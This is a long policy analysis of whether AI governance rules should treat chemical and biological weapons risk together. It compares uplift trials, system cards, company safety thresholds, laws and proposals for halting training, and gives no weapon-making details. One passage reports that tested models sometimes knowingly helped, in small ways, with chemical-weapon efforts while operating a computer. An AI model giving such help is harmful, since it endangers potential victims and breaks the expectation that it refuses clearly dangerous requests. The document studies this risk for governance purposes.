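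Two smaller laboratory studies listed by Gupta and colleagues add little evidence. One by Anthropic, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift. The other, a pilot with ten, leaned in favour of AI but was too small to support a conclusion. All the laboratory trials on the list concern biology, so there is no chemical result to compare with the one from Hong and colleagues.

A chemical trial might come out differently. Aum Shinrikyo's trained chemist could work from written knowledge, while its biologists could not. If the same is true of people with less training, AI's advice would be more useful in practice to a chemist than to a biologist. But chemists may find the same advice in books. A trial could distinguish between these possibilities by comparing AI with an ordinary internet search as aids to carrying out harmless substitute reactions in the laboratory.

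### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually release a new model with a "system card", a document describing its abilities and risks. These cards draw on evidence that outsiders can't easily obtain, such as expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model without safeguards. The conclusions are judgements by people who have seen the model's answers, and there is usually no control group.

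Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons, though it was unsure how limited. It was more worried about Claude Mythos 5, which without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of part of that model's system card. A later risk report makes a similar point about Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

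These findings about experts are more alarming than most of the trials with novices. But the judgement covers chemical and biological weapons together, so a reader can't tell whether a specialist would gain as much in chemistry as in biology. Anyone deciding whether a chemical finding should stop AI training would need to know this.

The trials behind such judgements seem to be mostly biological. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, describes one in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience worked on a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both much better because of the model and credible to carry out. The model tended to suggest complicated approaches and was poor at distinguishing workable plans from unworkable ones. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that someone who relies on AI may not know when it is wrong, although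 the users in this trial were trained biologists.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, asks Anthropic to strengthen its evidence by running larger human trials, developing new tests with third parties and letting others assess the risk independently. As far as the reviewers know, the newest automated test that Anthropic uses for novel chemical and biological weapons dates from May 2026. It covered the design of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, so it tests biology.

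In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly helped, in small ways, with efforts towards chemical weapons. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* explains that this happened in tests where the models operated a computer through its screen. The finding shows that the models did not reliably refuse in that setting, but it does not measure whether their help was useful.

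Evidence from real attackers is even harder to interpret. In the Indian case that Casper mentioned, people asked AI models about substances such as ricin. The former Boko Haram fighters used AI for conventional weapons. Nobody compared the results in either case with what the attackers would have managed without AI. Reports of misuse can show that people try to use AI for weapons, and sometimes which weapon they prefer, but not how much AI helps them.

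### Lower risk or less testing?

AI models have been tested far more for biological weapons risks than for chemical ones. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier human studies, nine of which deal only or mainly with biology. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes eight biological tests and one chemical exam, yet rates both risks "Limited", with some support from outside assessments. One Anthropic system card has a single short section on chemical risks and a long series of biological tests.

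*Mind the Chemical Gap* attributes the imbalance to developers concentrating on biology because a biological attack could kill more people. It adds that OpenAI treats chemical and biological capability as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for both. This account is more convincing than the explanation that testers looked at chemistry, found little to worry about and moved on. Gupta and colleagues' trial gives that second explanation some support, since it found no material chemical uplift, but most of the imbalance was there before the trial's results came out.

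That was a sensible use of a limited testing budget, but it means that the shortage of chemical evidence reflects a judgement about severity and is almost no guide to how much AI helps. A biological test is also a poor substitute for a chemical one, because a model may improve faster in one subject than in the other. In Gupta and colleagues' trial, the model's help reached expert level far more often in chemistry than in biology, which a biological test alone would not have shown.

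The newsletter attributes this complaint partly to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which released a report on AI in March 2026. Its support for this is weak, since the commentary it cites dates from November 2025, four months before that report. The developers' own documents show the broader imbalance, so that point doesn't depend on the OPCW.

*It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who works on AI, warns that "chem-bio" tests could overlook problems specific to chemistry if mostly biologists design them. Whether a chemical is dangerous can depend on how somebody makes it, in what quantity and in what form. An exam about 500 dangerous chemicals would therefore not show whether a model can plan a reaction or work out why one failed. The chemist wants tests of those abilities instead. DualChem comes closer to this, although it still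 consists of questions and answers.

A reader of the essay objected that biology deserves priority because a biological attack could become a pandemic, and no chemical attack could do comparable harm. The chemist agreed about the difference but replied that chemical weapons don't have to be as deadly as biological ones to justify separate tests. Both seem right, since chemical tests are worth having if AI could help someone kill a few hundred people, even if nobody would stop AI training over it.

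The evidence on chemical weapons is thin mostly because AI models have been tested less on them, so it doesn't prove that AI adds little or that there is a hidden danger. Better tests could show that AI helps chemists much more than people now think. That would make a chemical attack look more likely, but it wouldn't change how many people a given amount of poison can kill.

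## How do company policies, laws and international proposals treat the two?

Most rules on dangerous AI name chemical and biological weapons together. Several then set a threshold for harm that only a pandemic could meet, so including chemical weapons has little effect. Other rules set a threshold that a chemical attack would easily meet, but most of these call only for safeguards and published plans. Hardly any would halt training because a model can help with a chemical weapon.

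### Five company policies

The largest AI developers publish policies that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, found such thresholds in every policy it studied. Its examples of thresholds include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but not help with chemical weapons.

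The table compares five policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. The Google DeepMind row is based on the lab's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presented a framework focused on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection rated its model using the Open Safety Framework.

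| Policy and threshold | Weapons named | Who gets the help | Severity floor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Known chemical or biological | People with basic technical training | "Catastrophic damages", no number | Safeguards and security |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Novel chemical or biological | A well-funded team | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Safeguards on more uses, advice to governments |
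| OpenAI, High | Known chemical or biological | Novices with basic relevant training | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Safeguards before release, security during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | A novel threat as bad as the worst biological agents, or automated production of a biological one | Experts, or nobody | Possibly millions of deaths | Halt development until safeguards exist on paper |
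| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Attackers with low to medium resources | "Severe", no number | Safeguards and security |
| Meta, medium impact | Known chemical or biological | People with low or moderate skill | No number | Stop development if nothing else works |
| Meta, high impact | Biological only | Highly skilled people | No number | Stop development if nothing else works |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Chemical and biological, rated separately | Anyone | None | The rating informs the decision to release |

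All five cover both weapons, but only OpenAI's and Meta's promise to stop developing a model because of what it could do with either.

### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* set one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model met if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background. In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The July 2026 policy has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons. It still groups chemical and biological weapons together, with one threshold for known weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2).

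CB-1 doesn't specify a number of deaths. It applies to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", and a footnote elsewhere in the policy explains "catastrophic risk" as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A strict reading would exclude a chemical attack as deadly as Bhopal, but Anthropic seems to read the wording more loosely. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining an earlier revision of the policy, describes the safeguards that correspond to CB-1 as primarily about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources.

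Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. It previously covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Now a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The model would enable the team to get from designing an agent to deploying it, which would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading experts. The baseline for comparison is a world with no AI models better than those of 2023.

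Anthropic calls this a clarification and says its old arguments that models fell short of the threshold still hold. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, notes in its record *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic made that judgement alone and that outside reviewers or regulators might disagree.

They might have a point. Suppose a model lets a team of good chemists do five years' work in one, but they still need a famous toxicologist to finish. That might have met the old wording of CB-2, but it wouldn't meet the new wording because the model hasn't replaced the toxicologist. The difference matters for a model like Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic thinks can significantly help well-resourced attackers when it has no safeguards, because significant help is no longer enough for CB-2.

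Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Each threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, so the finding alone doesn't show whether the model reached CB-1 because of chemistry or biology.

### Could a chemical weapon ever meet CB-2?

A footnote limits CB-2 to weapons that could cause events "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Matching even the official COVID-19 count of 7 million deaths would take 56 of the military nerve-agent raids described earlier, and a team with a few million dollars could not carry out one such raid.

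The footnote refers to consequences, which could include economic damage as well as deaths. Counting economic damage doesn't much strengthen the case for treating chemical weapons like biological ones, because poisoning one city would not close schools, borders and businesses around the world for months, as COVID-19 did.

No known chemical weapon could meet the wording of CB-2. A new poison or toxin would still kill only as many people as the attacker had doses for, so the word "chemical" will probably never determine whether a weapon meets it.

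Neither threshold stops training. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that in the first version of the policy Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. In an April 2026 revision, it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

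Anthropic also says in the policy that it will aim to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This conditional promise is closer to an international agreement than a pledge to act alone would be, but the developers would be agreeing to strong safeguards and a good argument that they work, not to a training halt. Even for CB-2, the policy recommends protection that well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around.

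### OpenAI's joint category

OpenAI puts both weapons in one category, "Biological and Chemical". Its framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chemical attack could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, as the attack on Halabja did.

OpenAI also applies other tests before it will track a category closely. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Harm from a nerve agent that a science graduate made with a model's help would pass this test, but poisonings by criminals using an available poison would not, because they can already do this without AI.

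OpenAI's High threshold treats biological and chemical weapons alike. A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. It might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as a new agent comparable to those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Or, connected to laboratory equipment, it might make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. The second route excludes chemical weapons. The first could in theory include a chemical weapon, but OpenAI describes the danger as high mortality and easy transmission, with millions of deaths possible.

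The example also covers agents that aren't contagious, since the CDC's top class includes anthrax and botulinum toxin as well as smallpox and plague. A new toxin as dangerous as botulinum could arguably count as comparable, but an ordinary nerve agent could not.

OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. This trigger applies to only one company and in practice covers only biology. OpenAI also decides when the safeguards are good enough to resume, whereas an agreement between states would need someone else to decide.

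### Testing biology and reporting on both

OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for its whole biological and chemical category because biological weapons could do more harm, according to a footnote in its framework. The company still promises safeguards against both kinds of weapon.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety document for a product that carries out tasks on a computer, shows one result of this. OpenAI treated the launch as High in the joint category as a precaution, because it lacked definite evidence either way. But the document describes the High threshold as helping a novice to create "severe biological harm" and leaves out chemical harm, so a possible biological risk also put the model at High for chemistry.

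That makes little difference when the response is safeguards, since filtering some chemistry questions unnecessarily does only modest harm. It would matter more if a model were strong only in chemistry, because the biological tests would miss it.

OpenAI has shown it can divide the larger category. The April 2025 version puts nuclear and radiological threats in a separate list of "Research Categories", for risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand or measure well enough to track in the same way. If a model turns out to help with them, OpenAI will strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, because much of the relevant information is classified.

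A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's and the European Union's rules. It recombines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into a single scale with three tiers. Tier 2 and Tier 3 use nearly the same words as High and Critical. Under this framework, OpenAI won't release a model without further protection if the remaining risk is too high, but the document doesn't repeat the promise to halt development at Critical.

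This framework also has a lower severity threshold. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI describes the dangerous capability almost identically in both. It explains that the *Preparedness Framework* deals with the most serious risks and may define them differently from the law.

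The Tier 2 description gives the example of information that is as good as a conversation with an expert and that a non-specialist would struggle to find online. Chemical help could fit this example more easily than it fits the definition. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated most of the model's chemical help as expert-level, but the help did not make the chemical plans materially better. Such a model fits the first half of the example but arguably not the definition, which requires a real difference to what a novice could do.

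### Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had thresholds for amateurs and experts working on biological threats but none for chemical ones. By 2025 it had a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Under the September 2025 wording, a model meets that threshold if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional *expected* harm on a severe scale.

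Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a rule based on it can treat chemical and biological weapons differently without naming either. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises the chance of a chemical attack killing 1,000 people by ten percentage points, which adds 100 expected deaths. If it also raises the chance of a pandemic killing 64 million people by one in 100,000, that adds 640. The biological finding is more serious even though the change in probability is much smaller. But nobody can measure a change of one in 100,000, and the framework gives no number for "severe".

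Meta's framework distinguishes most clearly between chemical and biological weapons. In the February 2025 version, the scenario about people with low or moderate skill covers known biological and chemical weapons of "medium" impact, while the scenarios about highly skilled people cover only high-impact biological weapons. For all of these scenarios, Meta will stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable the scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. On paper, help with a chemical weapon could therefore stop development at Meta, while the same help would lead only to safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI. The conditions are strict, since "uniquely" excludes anything an attacker could do with another tool.

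Reflection rates Beam's chemical and biological risks separately but by the same standard, and rates both "Limited". A model is Limited if, compared with similar open-weight models, it does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threats. Separate ratings still require the company to give reasons for each. *Beam Model Technical Report* says Beam's chemical knowledge is comparable to that of other open-weight models and stays at the level of general, publicly available science.

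A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 10% with any current open-weight model and 11% with a new one. The new model's uplift would be nine percentage points under OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but only one under Reflection's, which compares it with similar models. If all open-weight models became steadily better at helping poisoners, each could still be rated Limited compared with the rest. If an agreement didn't specify the baseline, two countries could honestly test the same model and reach opposite findings.

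### Three sets of rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. Anthropic says that voluntary company policies informed both state laws and the code.

| Text | Weapons named | Severity floor | Strongest response |
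|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | CBRN | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | CBRN | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Do not release a model with an unreasonable risk |
| EU code of practice (2025) | CBRN | None in numbers | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable |

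SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the quality of the help, which must be "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition applies whether the person helped is a student or a professor, and a chemical weapon that could kill 51 people is enough to meet it. The law requires developers to publish how they manage such risks, follow what they published and tell the state about serious incidents, but it doesn't stop training.

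New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, apparently including the floor of 50. The final law takes effect in January 2027. Both states therefore combine a low floor with a mild response, which is reasonable because a mistaken finding does little harm.

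The EU code covers the risk that a model will significantly lower the barriers to CBRN attacks or accidents, or significantly increase their impact, and it sets no minimum death toll. OpenAI has copied this description of the risk into its own framework almost word for word. The code is the only one of the three that applies to development. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A finding that a model helps with chemical weapons could therefore stop work on it in principle, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can meet them by adding safeguards.

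### What international statements name

The international texts are less precise than the company policies, and none obliges a country to stop training.

In the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024, which China did not sign, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that severe risks could come from models able to meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They named no death toll, but agreed to work on shared thresholds for risks that would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for a summit in France in early 2025, but the summit ended without any.

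At the same meeting, sixteen companies went further and separately committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so whether the commitment covers chemical weapons depends on the company's policy. The table of company policies shows whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta include them.

Scientists from China and Western countries had already proposed red lines, meaning things AI systems must never do, at an International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024. One is that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. "Mass destruction" suggests many deaths, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons however few people they could kill. On a literal reading, helping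 to build one chlorine bomb would cross the line. The scientists wanted governments to register models and large training runs above certain thresholds, but did not call for a worldwide halt if an AI system crossed this line.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures signed in September 2025, asks governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026. Its main text warns of "engineered pandemics" and does not mention chemical weapons. An accompanying list of possible red lines covers chemical weapons by referring to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and would prohibit deploying AI systems that help with either kind of weapon. The difference is understandable, because a short public appeal needs the most alarming example, while a list for diplomats can follow existing treaties.

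Dario Amodei also used biological weapons as his example when he expressed hope in September 2026 for an agreement between the United States and China. He was talking about where agreement might be possible, which doesn't necessarily mean he thinks chemical weapons are unimportant, since his company's thresholds cover both.

Some proposals for a halt would not require anyone to find that a model helps with chemical or biological weapons. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would limit training by the amount of computation used.

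### Floors of 50, 1,000 and 1 million deaths

The laws in California and New York start at around 50 deaths, OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts in the thousands, and CB-2 starts in the millions. Whether a past event would qualify depends heavily on which threshold is used.

| Event | Deaths | Over 50? | Over 1,000? | Over 1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halabja, chemical, 1988 | 3,200–5,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
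| Ghouta, chemical, 2013 | 300 to more than 1,400 | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Khan Shaykhun, chemical, 2017 | About 90 | Yes | No | No |
| Tokyo subway, chemical, 1995 | 13 | No | No | No |
| Anthrax letters, biological, 2001 | 5 | No | No | No |
| Oregon salad bars, biological, 1984 | 0 | No | No | No |
| COVID-19, not an attack | At least 7 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every attack in the table that meets a threshold of 50 deaths was a chemical attack by a government. Halabja also meets a threshold of 1,000, and Ghouta may. Single attacks alone therefore suggest that a low threshold would apply mainly to chemical weapons. Counting whole wartime campaigns would add biological cases, such as Japan's use of disease in China, but the laws count deaths from a single incident.

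The exact definition matters most for smaller attacks. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI's summary of its legal duties mentions only deaths. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and, by a common count, severely injured about 50, which would put it just over SB 53's threshold. One estimate puts the damage from the anthrax letters at more than $1 billion, mostly for cleaning buildings, though whether that counts as property damage is a legal question.

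No chemical or biological attack has killed a million people. But the floor applies to how many people a weapon could kill, and only a biological weapon could plausibly kill a million. A clause that named both weapons and set the floor at a million deaths would therefore in effect cover only biological weapons.

It would not cover all biological weapons, though. Anthrax reaches a million deaths only in the highest of the 1993 estimates, which may be far too high. Including anthrax would require a lower number.

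The floor also has to be defined by either worst-case or average deaths. In the earlier example where one attempt in 100 starts a pandemic, the average is 640,000 deaths per attempt, so a floor of a million average deaths per attempt would exclude a pandemic weapon as well.

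## Does one trigger for both inflate or dilute the case for a halt?

One trigger for both weapons could both inflate and dilute the case for a halt. It might stop AI training over a harm too small to justify it, and governments that foresee this might refuse to sign. By rough estimates, adding chemical weapons increases the number of lives a halt could save by only a few per cent, so the effect of the word "chemical" on political support matters more.

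Nobody seems to have published either argument about AI halts. But critics of the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" have made similar arguments about wars and arms control, and some of their findings also apply to halts.

### When is a halt worth its cost?

A halt is worth its cost if that cost is smaller than the harm that only a halt would prevent. For one kind of attack, the yearly harm is:

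Δp × D × s

Here Δp is how much later models would raise the yearly chance of an attack, D is the number of deaths per attack, and s is the share of the harm that only a halt would prevent. Δp excludes the effect of the model that triggered the halt, because a halt leaves that model in use.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves s aside for now. Suppose the next models would raise the yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 1,000 people by two percentage points. That adds 20 expected deaths a year. Suppose they would also raise the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, fifty times as many, although the rise in probability is 200 times smaller.

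The chemical and biological risks would be equal if the chance of a pandemic rose by only 1 in 500,000 a year. No test of an AI model could detect a change that small, so neither side can prove its case by measurement.

The example probably overstates the chemical risk. START's database records about 16 deaths a year from all chemical, biological and similar agents, excluding use by states, so adding 20 would more than double the toll. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

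| Assumption changed | Extra chemical deaths a year | Extra pandemic deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,000 |
| Each chemical attack kills 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| The pandemic kills 64 million | 20 | 6,400 |
| The pandemic risk rises by 1 in a million | 20 | 10 |
| Each chemical attack kills 10,000, and the pandemic risk rises by 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 100 |

The chemical risk is larger than the biological risk only if AI adds extremely little to the chance of a pandemic, or if it adds very little and chemical attacks are also much deadlier than almost any on record.

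### Published estimates of the pandemic risk

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how AI might change the risk of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He started with about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For each group, he estimated how many could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, and how many would try in a given year. He estimated that an attack would have about a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people.

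Righetti then supposed that AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks, so that a further 10% of science graduates could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Under that assumption, the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work estimated somewhat smaller increases, from 0.1% to 0.6% for the chance of an epidemic and from 2,000 to 8,000 for yearly deaths.

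Compared with these estimates, the rise of 0.01 points in the invented example is very cautious. But Righetti's range for the higher-risk case runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. The range is so wide partly because he has to guess how many people want to start an epidemic, an intention too rare to measure. He assumes that about three in every hundred million science graduates would try to make a virus in a given year, and that AI would double that rate.

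The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Even if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that rise would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Adding as many deaths through chemical attacks that kill 1,000 people each would take about six more attacks every five years.

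Most participants expected AI to reach that score after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that an OpenAI model had reached it by April 2025. Either the risk has risen about fivefold, or a high score means less than the experts assumed. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation, because models from about that time did not visibly help novices complete the core tasks.

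Neither estimate covers chemical weapons, and no comparable estimate for them seems to exist. The two-point rise in the invented example is therefore only a guess, although the pandemic figures also rest largely on judgement.

### How much harm would only a halt prevent?

Safeguards could prevent much of the harm without a halt. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, and their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that developers made their models hard to trick into giving forbidden help and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, about a tenth of the increase would remain for a halt to prevent.

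A tenth of Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths is 1,200 a year. He equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each, so 1,200 deaths equate to about $10 billion. Nobody has a good estimate of the cost of a worldwide halt, but it could easily exceed $10 billion a year. On these central figures, even the pandemic risk doesn't clearly justify a halt if the safeguards work. Righetti concludes that the capability would probably call for targeted protective measures and does not propose a halt.

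The safeguards would work less well on open-weight models because users can remove them cheaply. The experts assumed that the leading models would stay under their developers' control when they gave their low estimate. If comparable models were free to download, safeguards would leave more of the harm for a halt to prevent.

Later models might also be much more dangerous. Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from 14,000 a year to 50,000 if AI could also help attackers identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic. A halt that began after models could teach laboratory skills, but before they could help identify such viruses, might prevent up to 36,000 deaths a year. Preventing those deaths is a better argument for a halt than the harm the triggering model could do, because a halt would not undo that harm.

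### Does a training halt suit chemical uplift?

A halt would prevent much less harm in the chemical case. At Righetti's rate, 20 expected deaths a year correspond to about $170 million. If a halt cost even $10 billion a year, chemical attacks alone would justify it only if they would kill about 1,200 more people a year without it, even with all other precautions in place.

Other precautions also suit chemical weapons fairly well. A large attack needs a lot of material, which gives suppliers and police more chances to notice, and developers can filter dangerous requests, though imperfectly. If an attack happens, emergency crews can detect the chemical, decontaminate people and treat them. Enemark points out that such crews are much less useful after a secret biological attack, because nobody calls them until people fall ill.

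If these precautions stopped 80% of the extra chemical attacks in the invented example, 4 of the 20 expected deaths would remain. If AI helped attackers get around precursor controls, as Jogalekar fears, and the precautions stopped only 40%, 12 deaths would remain. That increase is a good reason to improve the controls, but 12 deaths are still far too few to justify stopping AI training worldwide.

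Later models would probably also make less difference to the severity of a chemical attack than of a biological one. The death toll from a chemical attack is limited mainly by production and delivery, and a new agent would not remove those limits. A new pathogen, however, might spread further or kill more of the people it infects. A halt could therefore prevent biological harm that grows with each generation of models, but the chemical harm might not grow much. This is an inference from how the weapons work, and nobody has tested it.

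AI help for a state would be the exception. Suppose AI raised the yearly chance of a military nerve-agent raid by one percentage point, and such a raid would kill 125,000 people. That would add 1,250 expected deaths a year, more than the pandemic in the invented example. But a state would need factories and aircraft for the raid more than advice, and a halt on general-purpose models would probably not cover the state's own specialised tools.

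### How a bundled trigger could stop training too early

Under a bundled trigger, the halt begins when a model reaches either capability. The chemical one might well come first, since experts in Gupta and colleagues' trial rated the model's chemical help higher than its biological help. If a chemical finding came in 2028 and a biological one would have come in 2031, the parties would stop training three years earlier because of a harm that would not justify a halt by itself.

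Two tests are also more likely than one to produce a false alarm. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly finding the capability, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its joint chemical and biological threshold for novices. This led to no halt, because its policy requires only safeguards at that level. If reaching CB-1 had triggered an international halt, Anthropic and its competitors would have had to stop training more capable models.

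The case shows that a company will declare such a finding when it can accept the consequences. If a halt would follow, developers would have a strong reason to conclude that their models fell just short of the trigger. The lack of a disaster since then also doesn't show that a halt would have been wrong, because a few months is far too short a time to reveal a rare risk.

Bundling can also make the danger sound greater than it is. In the invented example, a chemical attack is more likely than a pandemic but kills fewer people. People who hear only that AI helps with "chemical or biological weapons" may combine the chance of a chemical attack with the death toll of a pandemic. That would give 200,000 expected deaths a year (2 per cent of 10 million), while the correct total for both weapons is 1,020.

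Something similar happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American officials spoke of a single threat from weapons of mass destruction, although Iraq was much more likely to have chemical weapons than nuclear ones. Enemark quotes a 2004 Carnegie Endowment report, which found that this "distorted the cost-benefit analysis of the war". He thinks the invasion would have been harder to justify if officials had described the threat accurately. After the invasion, the CIA used the term more carefully. Its report on the search for Iraq's weapons did not count a single chemical or biological artillery shell as a weapon of mass destruction, because one shell could do only limited damage.

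Kallenborn, in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, doubts that the public was simply confused. He cites a 2012 Washington Post poll in which 17% of respondents favoured military intervention in Syria, but 63% said they would if the government used chemical weapons on civilians. The question named chemical weapons, so people could support intervention without mistaking them for nuclear ones. The poll doesn't show whether respondents knew how many people such weapons usually kill.

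Definitions can expand as well. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) criticise recent efforts to class the drug fentanyl as a chemical weapon or a weapon of mass destruction. Enemark notes that American prosecutors have brought "weapons of mass destruction" charges against people with pipe bombs. A halt trigger that named chemical weapons but set no minimum severity could expand in the same way, so that help with making an illegal drug might arguably count.

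### How a bundled trigger could weaken the case for a halt

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky thought that grouping nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together made each harder to control. In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* (1998), he called it misleading to include chemical weapons at all, because they kill far fewer people for their weight, and suggested "weapons of terror" as a better name. Cirincione and his co-authors dropped the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" from their handbook on these weapons in 2005 because they thought it confused officials and helped to justify policies that more precise language would not support.

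George Perkovich, also of the Carnegie Endowment, warned that the shared label could make chemical weapons seem more valuable to the governments that have them. The label can also help those governments bargain. According to Enemark, Syria's president said in 2004 that he would give up his chemical and biological weapons only if Israel gave up its nuclear ones. Negotiators of a bundled AI agreement could face a similar problem, since chemical safeguards that nearly every government would accept might be delayed until all of them agreed to a halt, which few want.

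But these critics don't necessarily support a halt over biological weapons, since they mainly wanted to set nuclear weapons apart. Panofsky called the potential of biological weapons uncertain, and Enemark thinks mass destruction is a possible but unlikely result of a biological attack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, is more alarming and calls biological weapons made with AI a "qualitatively different threat class". One can accept the critics' reasons for separating chemical weapons and still disagree with them about biological weapons.

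An American commission on weapons of mass destruction left chemical weapons out of its 2008 report, *World at Risk*, reasoning that chemical terrorism would resemble an accident with hazardous materials and do far less harm than a nuclear or biological attack. The omission probably made the report's message clearer, but Tucker (2010) complained that policymakers, the media and the public had become complacent about chemical weapons. A halt agreement that left them out could also encourage complacency, unless another agreement covered them.

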